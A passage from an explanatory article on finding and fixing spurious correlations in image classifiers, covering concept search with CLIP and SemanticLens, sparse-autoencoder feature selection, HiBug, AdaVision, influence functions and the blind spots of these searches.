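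When the generated pictures contained only one of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, a randomly chosen photograph of an ox outscored a randomly chosen generated picture without one more than 98% of the time. This fell to 91% when the generated pictures contained all three, and "ox" was among the model's five most likely classes for over half of them. A palm tree alone therefore has a limited effect, which grows when other typical surroundings accompany it. A practitioner whose search found only the palm tree unit could have dismissed the problem or exaggerated it.

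Finding the units also does not guarantee that the bug can be fixed through them. Dreyer and colleagues examined a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of skin. Using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, they found units for plasters, rulers and reddened skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. The model relied heavily on plasters and red skin as signs that a patient did not have melanoma.

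The researchers first switched off 40 units that they had identified as spurious, out of the 512 in the model's second-to-last layer. This barely reduced the model's sensitivity to the artefacts. Adding a reddish tint to photographs without melanoma still lowered accuracy on them by more than 20%. The most likely reason is that other units carried some of the same information, including units that no search had matched to "red skin".

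Retraining worked much better. The search was most useful for finding training images with artefacts. The researchers found these images using the photographs that most strongly activated the suspicious units, then removed them from the training set. They also pasted artefacts onto random training images, so that a ruler or plaster no longer indicated the diagnosis. Retraining on the edited data greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to artefacts.

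### Finding sparse features for a named concept

A sparse autoencoder can spread a concept over several features, so a search that returns only the best match may miss part of it. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) presents a method that looks for the smallest set of features that represents a concept. The experiments used SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, so they do not show how well the method would work on a classifier.

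The search begins with generated pictures of the concept, such as horses. Segmentation software outlines the horse in each picture, which separates the patches that show a horse from those that show the background. Each feature then gets a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{horse})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{horse})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{other})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{other})}$$

Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average activation of feature *i* inside the outlines of horses or of other objects. If a feature accounts for 8% of all activation on horses and 1% on other objects, its score is 0.07.

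The software then trains linear classifiers to tell horse patches from background patches using only the top-scoring features. It looks for the smallest number of features, up to 64, that gives at least 95% of the accuracy possible with all of them. It finds this number by repeatedly halving the range, so it trains only a handful of classifiers.

So far, the method has shown only that the features contain information about horses. Baker tests whether the generator uses them by suppressing the features while it generates a horse, and by adding them while it generates something else. Averaged over 20 kinds of object, suppression stopped a separate classifier from recognising the object in 67.6% of the pictures that should have contained it. The classifier still recognised 99.0% of the other objects, so suppression did little damage to them.

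These figures come from a version that chooses the edit strength automatically. When Baker tuned the strength by generating and scoring many pictures, removal rose to 82.7%, compared with 93.7% for an earlier method, SAeUron. For adding objects, the new method with tuned strength had the best result of any combination tested.

The new method's main advantage is that it needs less computation than SAeUron. The version that produced the best results needs about an eighth as many calculations, including about 31 thousand trillion to tune the strength of the edit. Without tuning, finding the features for one concept takes about 28 trillion calculations. That is roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron needs, but SAeUron's figure includes tuning.

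For the woodpecker model, the equivalent test would be to suppress the features that respond to cacti and see whether the score for "gila woodpecker" falls. A practitioner would need photographs with the cacti outlined, since a classifier cannot generate these images itself. A small effect would not rule out that the model relies on cacti, because the melanoma case shows that information can remain in features the search did not select.

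### Searching for groups of errors

Several participants in Delft wanted the tool to do more of the searching, for instance by comparing the model's features with the expert's list and showing only the suspicious ones. Balayn and colleagues opposed fully automating this, because the relevance of some features is ambiguous and participants already trusted the tool too readily.

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) automates the search for groups of images on which a model does badly. The user describes the task to ChatGPT and asks it for relevant attributes. For a model that detects lipstick, the question was how to describe human appearance, and the attributes included gender, age and hair colour. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, then proposes values for each attribute, such as "blonde" for hair colour, based on a representative selection of images. Finally, it assigns each image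 one value for every attribute.

The software groups images that share a value or combination of values, and flags groups where the model's accuracy falls below a threshold. If matching images are also scarce in the training set, it reports a rare case. If the model's predictions are strongly associated with an attribute, it reports a spurious correlation. For example, the lipstick model tended to predict lipstick for women and no lipstick for men.

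Chen and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of models whose predictions correlated with a known feature. On the 457 problems where this correlation was at least 0.7, the method identified the right attribute in 84.9% and the exact value, or a synonym, in 72.6%. On the 352 problems where it was at least 0.8, the figures were 77.8% and 64.2%. These results do not show how well practitioners would interpret or act on the method's reports.

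Calling a correlation "spurious" also overstates what the method can establish. Women wear lipstick more often than men, so the predictions of a perfect lipstick detector would correlate with gender too. To find out whether the model uses gender, a practitioner would have to test it on men who wear lipstick and women who do not, or on images where only the lipstick has been edited.

AdaVision, also from 2023, leaves more work to the user. The user types a topic such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and the software retrieves matching pictures from a huge web collection and runs the model on them. The user marks the mistakes, and the next round of retrieval favours similar pictures. A language model suggests further topics. Chen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of human effort and cannot guarantee that users will find all the bugs.

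In the AdaVision study, 40 people looked for topics on which a model failed repeatedly, once with the tool and once with a version that did not steer retrieval towards earlier failures. In rounds of 15 or 20 minutes, 28 people found such a topic with AdaVision and 16 with the simpler version. Of the 34 who used the suggested topics, 24 found them helpful. The difference in how many people found a topic is direct evidence that a better search helps people find failures. Most research on explanations lacks this kind of evidence.

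Web pictures can also expose failures that the test set cannot. If every hooded merganser in the test set is on water, a web search might still find one on land, but only if a practitioner thinks to ask for it. AdaVision counts a picture as a success whenever the model names the object correctly, so an implicit failure remains hidden until someone finds a picture that makes it explicit.

### Tracing a prediction to training images

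The images that activate a unit most strongly may not be the ones the model learned that response from. For example, a photograph taken after training ended could activate a unit for cacti as strongly as any training image. To find out whether a training image influenced a prediction, practitioners have to estimate how the prediction would differ if the model had been trained without it.

The direct way to answer this is to remove the image, train the model again and compare the scores. Doing this for every photograph in a training set of 5,000 would mean training 5,000 models, and random variation between training runs could still hide small effects. Dreyer and colleagues refer to influence functions, a method Koh and Liang published in 2017 that estimates the effect without retraining.

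The basic idea of such estimates is clearest for a single training step. Training on an image *z* changes the model's weights *θ* by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss on *z*. With a step size *η*, the score for class *c* on another photograph *x* then changes by approximately

$$\Delta F_c(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta F_c(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The first gradient shows which weight changes would raise the score for *x*. The second shows which would raise the loss on *z*, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If learning *z* requires the same changes that raise the score for *x*, the result is positive and training on *z* has pushed the model towards that prediction. If the changes conflict, training on *z* has pushed the model away from it.

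A list of influential training images should be most useful when a few images cause the model's mistake. Suppose someone labelled a training photograph of a hairy woodpecker "gila woodpecker", and the model makes the same mistake on a similar test photograph. The mislabelled image might appear near the top of the list. A saliency map would be much less helpful, since Adebayo and colleagues found that models trained on right and wrong labels produce similar maps.

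The practitioner would still have to recognise the label as wrong, which may take an ornithologist. Even if the estimates of influence were accurate, people could overlook wrong labels on the list. To test whether the list helps, researchers could plant wrong labels in a training set and have participants check photographs either in order of influence or in random order. Comparing how many wrong labels each group found in an hour would show how useful the ranking was.

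The cactus bug would be harder to find this way. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contains a cactus, so removing any one photograph would hardly change the model, and none would stand out. The most influential images for a correct prediction would probably be other gila woodpeckers on cacti. These images are correctly labeled and seem relevant to the prediction, so the practitioner would have to notice that they all contain a cactus.

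### Blind spots in the search

Users can find only what they think to search for. This matters most for implicit failures, which participants in Delft rarely considered unless prompted. SemanticLens partly solves this by listing units that are relevant to a prediction but match none of the user's phrases. Dreyer and colleagues inspected such units and found the palm trees and watermarks behind the "ox" predictions. Browsing saliency maps can also reveal things users didn't think to search for.

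A language model is less likely to fill this gap, because it proposes attributes without access to the training images. For a bird classifier, it would probably suggest plumage, beak shape and habitat, but it is less likely to suggest a photographer's signature in the corner of the image.

The model behind the search can also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that portraits sharing seven attributes, including blonde hair and a serious expression, were scattered across CLIP's embedding space. A search may therefore return only some of the images that match in every way that matters to a practitioner. Specialised subjects may need their own model, such as the version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

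Such mistakes can distort the comparison between photographs with and without a feature. In the woodpecker example, suppose the search missed six photographs with a small cactus in the background, all of which the model labelled correctly. The true figures would then be 33 correct out of 36 with a cactus (92%) and 2 out of 14 without (14%). The search would have made the gap look much smaller than it was. A practitioner can check for this by looking through some of the photographs the search did not return.

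A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues found no unit in their ResNet50 for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and suggest that more training data might help. The model may lack this knowledge, but the knowledge might also be spread over several units, or the search model might not recognise the breeds. Before relying on an empty result, a practitioner can search for something the model certainly detects. If a search for "feathers" also finds nothing in a working bird classifier, the fault is probably in the search.
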